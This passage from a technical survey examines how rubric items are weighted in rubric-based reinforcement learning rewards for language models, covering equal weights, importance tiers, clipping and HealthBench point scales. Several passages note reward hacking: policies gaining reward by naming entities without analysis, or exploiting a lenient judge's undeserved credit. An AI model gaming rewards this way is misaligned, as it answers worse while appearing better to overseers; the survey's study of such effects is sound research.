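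McClelland also reports a practical case in which an automobile club specified weights for 11 attributes of 24 cars. Equal weights selected a car worth 59 points on the club's scale, while the club's weights selected one worth 68. Weights based only on the attributes' rank order selected the same car as the club's weights. In his two-attribute calculations, weights in the right order also avoided most of the loss, even when their sizes were inaccurate. These results support using coarse importance labels rather than equal weights or finely judged points.

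Unlike McClelland's set of options, a rollout group also contains answers that are worse in every respect, and these score lower under any positive weights. Trade-offs may matter more later in training, because once the policy reliably meets the easy items, the items that still vary may be ones it struggles to meet together.

The data in the older studies were also fixed, because applicants' grades stayed the same whatever weights the psychologists tried. A policy, however, changes its answers in response to the reward. Under equal weights, a correct triage decision and a reminder to drink water receive the same credit, although the reminder is far easier to produce. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test of this incentive on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, using the usual weighted sum. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about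 1 point. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming a specific entity without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3, so an answer with both changes could score higher than the original.

### Reward gain: equal weights with unequal influence

When a judge returns a continuous score for each item instead of a 0-or-1 verdict, equal weights no longer give the items equal coefficients. Fan and colleagues ask the judge whether an answer meets an item, then score the item as the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". The score is positive when the judge assigns a higher probability to "Yes", and it increases with the judge's confidence in that answer.

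An item's reward gain is its mean score on answers that truly satisfy it minus its mean score on answers that do not. In a plain average of K items, satisfying item j raises the expected reward by gain_j / K, not by 1/K. If the designer gives item j a weight w_j, the increase is proportional to w_j × gain_j.

Fan and colleagues measured the gains on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every item. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of about 9.3. The gains still varied after the scores were converted to 0-or-1 verdicts, with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. For such verdicts, the gain is the rate at which the judge gives credit when it is deserved minus the rate when it is not. An item that the judge grades unreliably therefore counts for less than its nominal weight.

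To find out how unequal gains affect rankings, they split the difference in reward between two answers into three parts:

reward_1 − reward_2 = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

Let S_1 and S_2 be the numbers of items that answers 1 and 2 truly satisfy. Let y_1j be 1 if answer 1 truly satisfies item j and 0 otherwise, and define y_2j the same way for answer 2.

- Base signal = mean gain × (S_1 − S_2) / K. This would be the whole expected difference if all the gains were equal.
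- Gain imbalance = sum_j (gain_j − mean gain)(y_1j − y_2j) / K. It is positive when the answer that satisfies more items also satisfies the ones with high gains.
- The residual collects the remaining variation, which is how far each score lies from the judge's typical score for a satisfied or unsatisfied item.

For example, if three items have gains of 2, 2 and 8, the mean gain is 4. Suppose answer 1 satisfies the first two items and answer 2 satisfies the third. The base signal is 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 in favour of answer 1, and the gain imbalance is (−2 − 2 − 4)/3 = −2.67. With no residual, these sum to −1.33, so answer 2 wins although it satisfies fewer items. If answer 1 had instead satisfied the first and third items and answer 2 only the second, the gain imbalance would be +1.33 and answer 1 would win by 2.67.

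Consistent with this pattern, the raw scores on PointRubric with the Mistral judge ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance was positive and 86.4% when it was negative.

The obvious remedy is to equalise the gains. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to shift and rescale each item's scores so that failing answers averaged 0 and satisfying answers averaged 1. They then counted the groups in which the rewards ranked all the answers correctly. RubricHub-6, their other dataset, has 16 items and six answers per prompt, and a model supplied its labels.

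| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Gains equalised | 0-or-1 verdicts | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 31.41% | 77.22% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 2.30% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 62.83% | 85.37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 17.17% | 42.12% |

Equalising the gains made the rankings worse in every row, even though the rescaling used information that no training run would have. Rescaling removes the gain imbalance, but it also divides each item's residual by its gain. An item that the judge barely distinguishes has a small gain, so the division magnifies its noise relative to the other items.

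The figures for 0-or-1 verdicts are low partly because these verdicts produce many ties, and a tie counts as an error if one answer truly satisfies more items. The experiment defines the correct order as the order by number of satisfied items, so it measures how well the scores recover the equal-weight ranking. It does not test whether this ranking puts better answers first.

### Dual-centre clipping

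The last column of the table shows dual-centre clipping, Fan and colleagues' own remedy. This method leaves the gains unequal but limits how much any one item can contribute to the difference between two answers. For each prompt, it pools the scores of all answers on all items, sorts them, and splits them into a low and a high cluster at the point that minimises the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. It then raises scores below the low cluster's median to that median, lowers scores above the high cluster's median to that median, and averages the results.

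Suppose answer 1 scores 1, 1 and −2 on three items, and answer 2 scores −1, −1 and 4. The raw averages are 0 and 0.67, so answer 2 wins because of one very confident judgement. The best split of the six scores puts −2, −1 and −1 in the low cluster and 1, 1 and 4 in the high one, with medians of −1 and 1. Clipping the scores to the range between these medians changes the averages to 0.33 and −0.33, so answer 1 wins.

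Clipping mostly helped where the decomposition predicts. Among pairs with a negative gain imbalance, it corrected 58 and made 24 wrong that had been correct. Most of the improvement appears to come from the upper limit, since clipping only from above ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping on both sides.

Fan and colleagues then used the scores as GRPO rewards. They trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 items each, sampling eight answers per prompt and using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. They tested the models on WritingBench, a separate writing benchmark, where the untrained model scored 43.3. The mean score over three seeds was 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 after training on the judge's probability of "Yes" and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.42 for each method, so the gaps are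 much larger than the variation between runs.

The ranking results do not fully explain these gaps. With the Qwen judge, probabilities and raw scores ranked complete groups about equally well, but training on the probabilities produced a better writer. GRPO also depends on the size of the differences in reward, and one extreme score can dominate an answer's advantage even when the order is correct. Fan and colleagues did not report a run with 0-or-1 verdicts, so it is unclear how much clipping would improve on the verdicts that most rubric training uses.

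They also tested whether unequal weights rank answers better, this time on PointRubric's test split. The dataset gives hard items a weight of 3 and soft items a weight of 1, and the correct ranking in this test came from the same weights. Even so, across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, applying these weights to the judge's scores beat equal weights in four, lost in four and tied in two. An item's coefficient depends on its weight times its gain, so a weight of 3 does not necessarily give an item three times the influence of one with a weight of 1.

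Fan and colleagues trained a small neural network on labelled rankings to calculate weights from the judge's scores and each item's type. These weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten combinations, by 5.2 points in one and by about 2 points or less in the other eight. They warn that this approach is prone to overfitting.

### Equal against unequal weights in training

Very few published training runs compare equal and unequal weights on the same items, and several of those also change something else. Most report small differences. Gunjal and colleagues found that including importance weights made little difference to the trained model's overall score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum cut a medical model's score on held-out physician items from 54.1 to 26.0, and changing the weights did not prevent the fall. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) varied the weight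 ratio between hard rules and general principles and concluded that the ratio was not the dominant factor in training.

*RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared weights that the judge generated for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. Across three models, the fixed set gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most 1 point. This is evidence against tailoring weights to each task, but not for equal weights, because the fixed weights came from a heuristic and were not necessarily equal.

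The clearest advantage over uniform averaging comes from weights that change during training. *CompoWorld* gives more weight to items that the policy satisfies less often. Its reweighted run started at about 0.63, compared with about 0.68 for the uniform run, but near step 110 it reached about 0.75, compared with about 0.70.

The small differences between fixed weightings fit Dawes's flat maximum, but the weights in these studies could also have been too close to equal to matter. Overall scores may also hide an effect, because a change in weights should show first in how often the policy meets the reweighted items. *Focal Reward* (2026) examined individual items and found that fixed weights brought only mild improvements on those with the most room to improve.

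## Importance tiers: essential, important, optional

A tier system sorts rubric items into a few levels of importance and gives every item in a level the same weight. The rubric writer only has to decide whether an item is, say, essential or optional, which is easier than choosing its exact weight. McClelland's results suggest that even this coarse ordering can avoid most of the loss from weighting all items equally.

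*Not All Criteria Matter* gives an example about the capital of France. One answer names Paris. The other names the wrong city but adds a heading and a friendly closing, so with equal weights it wins by two items to one. If correctness has a weight of 1.0 and the two stylistic items have 0.3 each, the correct answer wins by 1.0 to 0.6. If the wrong answer met four stylistic items at that weight, it would win again, by 1.2 to 1.0.

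The values 1.0 and 0.3 come from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI released in July 2025 and published at ICLR 2026.

### From labels to weights

Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write the rubrics: GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 scientific ones. The model receives a question and a reference answer, writes 7 to 20 items and puts each item in one of four categories:

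- Essential: critical facts or safety checks. An answer that misses one is invalid.
- Important: reasoning, completeness or clarity that strongly affects quality.
- Optional: helpful style or extra depth.
- Pitfall: common mistakes or omissions.

The model also assigns points to each item, but Gunjal and colleagues used only the categories in training and set each category's weight by hand. The table paraphrases the four example items in their medical prompt. The items concern a multiple-choice question about the best scan for stones in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder.

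| Item | Category | Points | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan | Essential | 5 | 1.0 |
| Explains that this scan detects stones of varying size and composition | Important | 3 to 4 | 0.7 |
| States that the final answer is (B) | Optional | 1 to 2 | 0.3 |
| Does not mention that (B) is correct | Pitfall | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

For the first three categories, the training weight equals the midpoint of the point range divided by 5. The same rule would give pitfalls a weight of 0.3, but their hand-chosen weight is three times that.

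The last two items overlap, because choosing (B) both meets the optional item and avoids the pitfall. That choice earns 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, more than the 1.0 for identifying the right scan, which is the only essential requirement. An answer that names the scan and chooses (B) without any explanation therefore scores 2.2/2.9 = 0.76, while one that names and explains the scan but never chooses an option scores 1.7/2.9 = 0.59.

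These figures assume that avoiding a pitfall earns credit, as Gunjal and colleagues intended. If the judge instead read the example literally and gave credit for the omission, the first answer would score 0.45 and the second 0.90, and training would discourage the policy from choosing an option. Gunjal and colleagues include the judge prompts for their other methods but not for item-by-item marking, so it is unclear how the judge treated such items.

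The choice of tier can also be inconsistent. In the same prompt, Gunjal and colleagues tell the model to list a requirement to state the final answer clearly as an essential item if the question's format calls for one. This requirement has a weight of 0.3 in the table, so it could have a weight of 1.0 in another rubric.

### Tier ratio and tier count

With weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important items and 0.3 for optional items, an essential item counts about 3.3 times as much as an optional one. It outweighs three optional items (0.9) but not four (1.2) or two important items (1.4). One important and one optional item together equal one essential item, so an answer that meets only the essential item gets the same total as one that meets only the other two. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that a reward based on fixed points can never distinguish between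 answers with equal totals.

The tier ratio only compares single items. A whole tier's share of the weight also depends on how many items it contains:

share of tier t = n_t w_t / sum_s (n_s w_s)

where n_t is the number of items in tier t, w_t is the weight of each, and the sum runs over all tiers. The next table applies this formula to the medical training set.

| Tier | Items | Share of items | Weight | Share of total weight |
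|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 47,584 | 30.7% | 1.0 | 42% |
| Important | 52,748 | 34.1% | 0.7 | 33% |
| Optional | 34,261 | 22.1% | 0.3 | 9% |
| Pitfall | 20,215 | 13.1% | 0.9 | 16% |

Compared with equal weights, the tiers raise the essential items' share of the total weight from 31% to 42% and cut the optional items' share from 22% to 9%. The essential tier has 4.6 times the weight of the optional tier because each essential item weighs 3.3 times as much as an optional one and there are 1.4 times as many of them. The science set is similar, with 39% of the weight on essential items, 34% on important ones, 9% on optional ones and 18% on pitfalls.

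Individual rubrics can be far from this average. Consider two invented rubrics with eight items each:

| Tier | Rubric 1: items | Rubric 1: share of weight | Rubric 2: items | Rubric 2: share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1 | 22% | 4 | 61% |
| Important | 2 | 31% | 2 | 21% |
| Optional | 4 | 27% | 1 | 5% |
| Pitfall | 1 | 20% | 1 | 14% |

In the first rubric, the critical fact is the only essential item and is worth 22% of the total. The optional items together outweigh it, even though the tier weights are the same as before. In the second, the essential tier has the most weight, but each essential item is worth only 15%. Labelling more items essential therefore increases the tier's share of the total but reduces the share of each item in it.

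Long rubrics also dilute essential items. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring this with failure score retention, the largest fraction of the full score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one core item (one that a panel of experts considers necessary) and meeting all the others. By Gunjal and colleagues' own definition, an answer that misses an essential item is invalid. But if the items labelled essential are the core, an answer whose only failure is one of them keeps about 82% of the reward on an average medical rubric, which has 7.5 items, and 93% on a rubric with 20 items in the same proportions.

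Pass rates change the balance again during training. In the GRPO formula, an item's effect on the policy is proportional to w_j p_j (1 − p_j), where w_j is its weight and p_j is its pass rate. If 90% of answers meet an essential item with weight 1.0 and 50% meet an optional item with weight 0.3, the coefficients are 1.0 × 0.09 = 0.090 and 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The essential item has 3.3 times the weight but only 1.2 times the coefficient. If its pass rate rises to about 92% while the optional item's stays at 50%, the optional item has the larger coefficient.

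### How tiers performed in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They compared three ways of turning a rubric into a reward:

- RaR-Explicit: explicit aggregation, which is the normalised weighted sum, here with the tier weights.
- RaR-Implicit: implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the category labels and gives one rating from 1 to 10.
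- RaR-Predefined: the judge marks four general items, which are the same for every prompt and have equal weights. They cover correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness.

They also trained two baselines without rubrics. In Direct-Likert, the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 with no further guidance. In Reference-Likert, it rates the answer against a reference answer.

RaR-Implicit did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over Direct-Likert of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. An unofficial summary of their conference paper lists overall HealthBench scores of 31.2% for RaR-Implicit, 29.7% for RaR-Explicit, 28.9% for Reference-Likert, 25.5% for Direct-Likert and 12.5% for RaR-Predefined. These figures need some caution, since 31.2 is only 22% higher than 25.5. The 31% gain may refer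 to one aspect of HealthBench rather than the overall score.

The poor result for RaR-Predefined is not evidence against equal weights, because the method differs from RaR-Explicit in its items as well as its weights. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the result to generic items that miss what a particular question requires.

Gunjal and colleagues also say that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle" and are difficult to tune. Their main evidence is the gap between RaR-Implicit and RaR-Explicit, which could have other causes. Unlike RaR-Explicit, a judge that rates the whole answer can penalize an error that no item covers and can fail an answer that lacks an essential fact. They acknowledge that they did not investigate other weighting schemes, so they did not test how sensitive the results are to the values 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

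A weakness of implicit aggregation is that nobody knows how much each item contributed to the rating. The judge is given the word "Essential" instead of a number, and may weight it differently from one answer to the next.

The choice of judge also affected the results. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four different judges and scored them on synthetic medical rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini, the policy scored 27.9% after RaR-Implicit training and 25.3% after Direct-Likert training. With Qwen-7B-Instruct, the smallest judge, the scores were 26.7% and 22.0%. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the two scores were nearly equal, at 25.0% and 24.9%.

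### Removing the labels

The most direct test of the tiers is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing, trained on others, and reported these overall scores:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential items only | 34.9% |
| All items, no tier labels | 38.8% |
| All items except pitfalls | 37.2% |
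| All items, with tier labels | 37.2% |

Removing the labels raised the score by 1.6 points, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. How to interpret this depends on the aggregation method, which the table does not name. With explicit aggregation, removing the labels gives every item the same weight, so the experiment compares tiers with uniform averaging and suggests that the tiers were useless or slightly harmful. With implicit aggregation, removing the labels only takes some words out of the judge's prompt. In that case, none of the runs used the four tier weights, and the table provides no evidence about them.

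A related experiment on the same 1,000 prompts makes implicit aggregation the more likely choice. It compares sources of rubrics and uses implicit aggregation for all of them:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
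| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |

The fifth row seems to describe the same set-up as the ablation's complete rubric, which scored 37.2%. If both used implicit aggregation, two runs of the same set-up differed by 1.3 points, almost as much as removing the labels changed the score. If the ablation used explicit aggregation, the weighted sum beat the overall rating on these prompts, contrary to the paper's main result. In either case, the results don't support a firm conclusion about tiers.

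The ablation gives one score for each set-up, without error bars or any sign of repeated training. Gunjal and colleagues ran the GPQA-Diamond test ten times per model, but this only measures variation between test runs. Training the same policy again from a different random seed might change the score by more. The ablation figures are from the October 2025 version of the paper, and the ICLR abstract repeats that version's headline gains of 31% and 7%.

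As a rough estimate, suppose scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points and two models' scores correlate at 0.5. Over 1,000 prompts, the difference between the models' average scores then has a standard error of 0.95 points, which gives a margin of about 1.9 points for the choice of test prompts. The 1.6-point effect of the labels is within that margin. The 2.3-point gap between essential items only and the complete labelled rubric exceeds it, although variation between training runs could make the margin larger.

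Even if the ablation did use the tier weights, a small effect was likely. With the medical set's tier shares, the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean is 0.126. Rozeboom's formula then gives a correlation between the tier-weighted reward and the plain average of about 0.94 if the items are uncorrelated, or 0.98 if they correlate at 0.2 on average. Training runs with and without tiers would therefore rank most answers almost identically. The exceptions are prompts on which the essential items conflict with the rest, as in the earlier medicine example. An improvement on those prompts could easily go unnoticed in an average score over 1,000 mixed prompts.

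The ablation gives clearer evidence against dropping the other items altogether. The essential-only run, which in effect sets their weights to zero, scored lowest. One reason may be that HealthBench's physician-written items also cover content that the rubric-writing model labeled only important or optional. Another may be that the reward becomes coarser. An average medical rubric has only about 2.3 essential items, and a reward based on two equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts can take just three values, so many of the 16 answers in a rollout group would tie. Judge errors would also matter more. With explicit aggregation, the error formula from Bhattarai and colleagues gives a variance nearly three times as large for 2.3 essential items as for the complete tiered rubric.

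The content of the rubric appears to matter more than the importance labels. In the comparison of sources, showing the rubric-writing model a reference answer raised the trained policy's score from 32.0% to 35.9%. Without a reference answer, scores ranged from 31.1% with rubrics written by Qwen-32B-Instruct to 34.2% with rubrics written by GPT-4o. Both differences are larger than the 1.6 points from the labels, although these were apparently single runs too.

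### Why the pitfalls had no effect

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls did little because good ones are hard to write. The rubric-writing model has to predict the mistakes that the policy will make, which often takes human experience. If a pitfall describes a mistake that the policy never makes, the item is saturated from the start and has no direct influence on training.

This explanation is plausible, but there are two other possible explanations based on the prompt. A pitfall that begins "Does not mention" often restates a positive item, as in the ureter example, so removing it leaves the requirement in place. And if the judge read some of these pitfalls literally, those pitfalls rewarded omissions, which could have cancelled the benefit of the well-worded ones. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations because it reports only overall scores. The pass rate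 of each pitfall before and after training would show whether the items were saturated, and the judge's verdicts on answers with known omissions would show whether it read the pitfalls literally.

In the rubric collections that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, most of the reward weight goes to items that check whether an answer contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Much less goes to items that require the judge to check that a statement is true or that something unwanted is absent. During training, the policy improved greatly on the first kind of item, but its results on the second kind stayed flat or declined. Pitfalls are mostly meant to be of the second kind, and they make up only 13% of the items in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set.

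### Which behaviours improved

HealthBench reports separate scores for accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. These scores could show whether tiers lead a policy to improve more on facts and less on presentation. Gunjal and colleagues plot all five for their main methods without giving the values, and they mostly discuss overall scores. They give no breakdown for the ablation. A run with labels could therefore have been more accurate but less complete than a run without them and still have received nearly the same overall score.

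GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the finished policies. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this judge often gives undeserved credit, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes could score higher in both training and testing.

### Steeper tiers and hard requirements

The fixed-weight comparisons described earlier did not test Gunjal and colleagues' values. *Think-with-Rubrics* varied the ratio between hard rules and general principles, and *RUBAS* weighted broad dimensions of quality rather than importance labels. A direct test would keep the items, labels and judge fixed, train with several tier ratios, and report how often the policy met the items in each tier. The weights could also change during training, as they do in *MetaRubric*.

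Some benchmarks use much steeper scales. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, has 129 items in four levels with base weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1, so it takes 13 items at the lowest level to outweigh one at the highest. If the essential, important and optional items in the medical set had weights of 12, 5 and 2, they would carry 63%, 29% and 8% of the total weight. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights and pitfall items excluded, the shares would be 50%, 39% and 11%. A steeper scale makes it harder for lesser items to outweigh essential ones, but it also makes the reward depend more on a few verdicts.

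*MBABench-2.0* also limits the effect of item counts by fixing each category's share of the total score. The assumptions category, for example, always counts for 7%, so adding items to it changes only how that 7% is divided. Within the category, the benchmark multiplies the weights of some items by 0.35. This lowers certain "important" items from 2 to 0.70, below the "not absolutely crucial" items at 1, so a later adjustment can reverse the labels' order.

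*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead makes the essential tier a gate. The method first computes the usual weighted sum of item scores, each between 0 and 1. It then sets the reward to zero if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential item, or at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more of them.

In the earlier medicine example, answer A gave the correct dose and little else, B recommended an overdose, C was correct and thorough, and D was well organised but omitted the dose. Their tier-weighted rewards were 0.49, 0.33, 0.85 and 0.74. If the correct dose is the only essential item, the gate reduces the rewards for B and D to zero and leaves those for A and C unchanged. The advantages become +0.43 for A, −0.93 for B, +1.44 for C and −0.93 for D. Training now makes A more likely and D less likely, the reverse of what it did without the gate.

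The gate also hides differences between answers. B and D now receive the same reward, although B recommended an overdose and D did not. If all the answers in a group fail an essential item, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if the answers differ on other items. An ordinary weighted sum would still give the better answers in that group higher rewards. A gate therefore needs essential items that the policy can already meet sometimes. It also needs a judge that marks them reliably, because one wrong verdict can reduce the entire reward to zero.

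## Point values set by experts

A point scale offers more weights than the three or four in a tier system, so an expert can record that one piece of advice matters slightly more than another. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's May 2025 benchmark, whose items are worth between −10 and +10 points. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months.

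Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, reprint part of a rubric for an emergency. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint, that clotting factor has not stopped the bleeding and that blood pressure is falling. The four items, in paraphrase, are:

- +10: tells the user to call for help, such as a rapid response team, in the first one or two sentences.
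- −10: fails to direct the user to emergency help.
- +7: mentions giving fluids.
- +8: recommends clotting factor with a specific dose.

The positive points add up to 25, and an answer's score is its total points divided by that sum. An answer scores 10/25 = 0.40 if it only tells the user to call for help immediately. It scores (7 + 8 − 10)/25 = 0.20 if it covers the fluids and the dose but never mentions emergency help.

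The first two items concern the same behaviour. An answer gets +10 for an immediate emergency call, 0 for a later one and −10 for none. Because the physicians wrote both a reward and a penalty, the call can change the result by 20 points, or 0.8 of the score, although no single item can be worth more than 10.

### Clipping scores below zero

Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score at zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* clips only the mean. Yang and colleagues report a score of −0.25 for one answer, so they evidently don't clip every answer's score either.

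Clipping each answer's score at zero raises the reported mean whenever any score is negative. If a model scores 0.75 on one conversation and −0.25 on another, its mean is 0.25 without clipping and 0.375 with it. The gap is largest for weak models and hard questions, where negative scores are most common.

Clipping also changes what the policy learns in training. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the haemophilia question and none mentions emergency help.

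| Answer covers | Points | Score | Advantage | Clipped score | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fluids nor dose | −10 | −0.40 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fluids | −3 | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Dose | −2 | −0.08 | +0.09 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fluids and dose | 5 | 0.20 | +1.41 | 0.20 | +1.73 |

With clipping, the first three answers all receive a reward of zero, so training discourages the answer with the correct dose as strongly as the one with no useful advice. If the fourth answer were missing, every reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

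All four answers lose 10 points for the same fault, so without clipping the penalty doesn't affect the advantages. With clipping, the penalty pushes most of the scores below zero, and setting those scores to zero hides how the answers differ on other items.

Clipping negative scores to 0 can also help. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, one terrible answer can shrink the differences between the advantages of the good ones. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and −1.0, the advantages of the first and third differ by 0.53. Raising the last score to 0 increases that difference to 1.20. Clipping therefore helps the policy learn from good answers, but the policy learns less from bad ones, so clipping is a poor choice when most answers are bad.

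In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained with per-answer clipping and only four answers per prompt. They don't report how often several answers tied at zero. They used the easier 4,000 HealthBench conversations and a lenient judge, both of which would make such ties rarer.

### The same five points in short and long rubrics

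Physicians assign points on a fixed scale, but the score divides those points by the rubric's positive total, so an item's weight depends on the other items in its rubric. A 5-point item counts for 0.25 in a rubric with 20 positive points and 0.0625 in one with 80. A 10-point instruction in a rubric with 100 positive points changes the score by 0.10, while a 2-point formatting item in a rubric with 10 changes it by 0.20.

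The final HealthBench score gives every conversation the same weight, however many items its rubric contains. A 5-point item can therefore have much less influence in a long rubric than in a short one, even when the physicians who wrote the two rubrics agree on how many points it deserves.

GRPO usually reduces the imbalance, because the positive total doesn't affect the advantages within a prompt. An item's influence depends instead on its points divided by the standard deviation of the answers' raw point totals. These totals usually vary more in longer rubrics, so an item with the same points still counts for less there.

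The next table compares rubrics with 4 and 16 items, where each item is worth 5 points. Half of the answers meet each item that varies. The first row shows how much meeting one more item changes the reward, and the other rows show how much it changes the advantage.

| Case | 4 items | 16 items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, before GRPO | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| Advantage, unrelated items | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
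| Advantage, items that correlate at 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| Advantage, only 4 unrelated items vary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

When items are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of items, so a rubric four times as long halves the effect of each item. If the items tend to agree, the standard deviation grows faster and the ratio moves back towards 4. In the last row, all the answers get the same verdict on 12 of the 16 items. Those 12 don't add to the standard deviation, so the other four have the same influence as in the short rubric. If training didn't divide by the standard deviation, the ratio would be 4 in every case.

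The benchmark *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by fixing the length of its rubrics. Each of its 2,500 Chinese medical cases has exactly 30 equally weighted items, so an item is always worth 1/30. The paper acknowledges that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is, and it leaves weighting to future work.

Physicians also wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them against the rubrics. The answers met 10.2 of the 30 items on average, or 34%. An answer that earns a full score on such a rubric would therefore cover far more than a physician would normally write. If HealthBench rubrics are similar, a policy that maximises its share of the points will learn to write much fuller answers than physicians do.

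### Importance numbers written by a model

Expert points are expensive, and a language model can produce numbers of the same kind in seconds. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduces a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which works like this:

1. Several small models answer an instruction, so the answers vary in quality.
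2. A 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the answers, lists the ways an answer could fail and turns them into yes-or-no requirements. It gives each requirement an importance from 0 to 100.
3. The same model scores two new answers from 0 to 100 on each requirement. It does this 25 times and the program averages the scores. For requirements that code can check exactly, the program also averages in the result of the check.
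4. The program calculates each answer's weighted average and labels the higher-scoring answer "chosen" and the other "rejected".
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one.

The researchers added one requirement to every checklist by hand, with an importance of 100. To meet it, a response must answer directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable style. They added it because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

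The printed importance numbers cover a narrow range. For a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service, they are 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75. If the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, these weights could only break ties between answers that meet the same number of requirements, because any set of requirements is worth less than any larger set. For example, the two highest weights total 190 and the three lowest total 230. With the judge's graded scores, the weights can reverse a close result, but the weighted and equally weighted totals have a correlation of about 0.99 by Rozeboom's formula for unrelated items.

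The positive points in the haemophilia rubric are also close together, at 10, 8 and 7. That rubric differs from the dyspraxia checklist in having a 10-point penalty, which lets one behaviour outweigh two others. RLCF has no negative numbers, so the highest weight a model can assign to avoiding a disastrous failure is 100, the same as for any other essential requirement.

DPO further limits the effect of the importance numbers. The program uses them to choose the preferred answer in each pair, but the size of the preference doesn't enter the training. The program keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one requirement, regardless of its importance, so a pair can qualify because of a requirement with low importance.

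RLCF improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks in the study. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. When the same judge instead gave each answer a single overall score, the share fell to 70.3%. This comparison supports splitting an instruction into requirements, but it doesn't test the importance numbers, because the single overall score had no requirements to weight.

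Ye and colleagues compared expert and synthetic points more directly, training one policy on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and another on 4,000 synthetic ones with their own rubrics and points. The synthetic data helped, but less than the physicians' data. Since the conversations and items also differed, the points may not have contributed to the gap.

### Do points carry more information than tiers?

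Finer weights are only useful if they change how the reward ranks answers. Suppose a rubric has ten unrelated items, worth 1 through 10 points respectively, with equally variable verdicts. Three tiers could replace the points, with a weight of 2 for items worth 1 to 3 points, 5.5 for items worth 4 to 7, and 9 for the rest. The tiered total correlates with the original at 0.99, compared with 0.89 for equal weights, so three tiers recover nearly all the difference between points and equal weights.

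The remaining detail is useful only if experts agree on it. Suppose two physicians assign points to the same ten items, and each physician's points differ from a shared underlying value by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their totals would correlate at about 0.91. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation would be about 0.97, which is below the 0.99 between points and tiers. Unless the errors are smaller than that, switching to tiers would change the reward less than asking a different physician.

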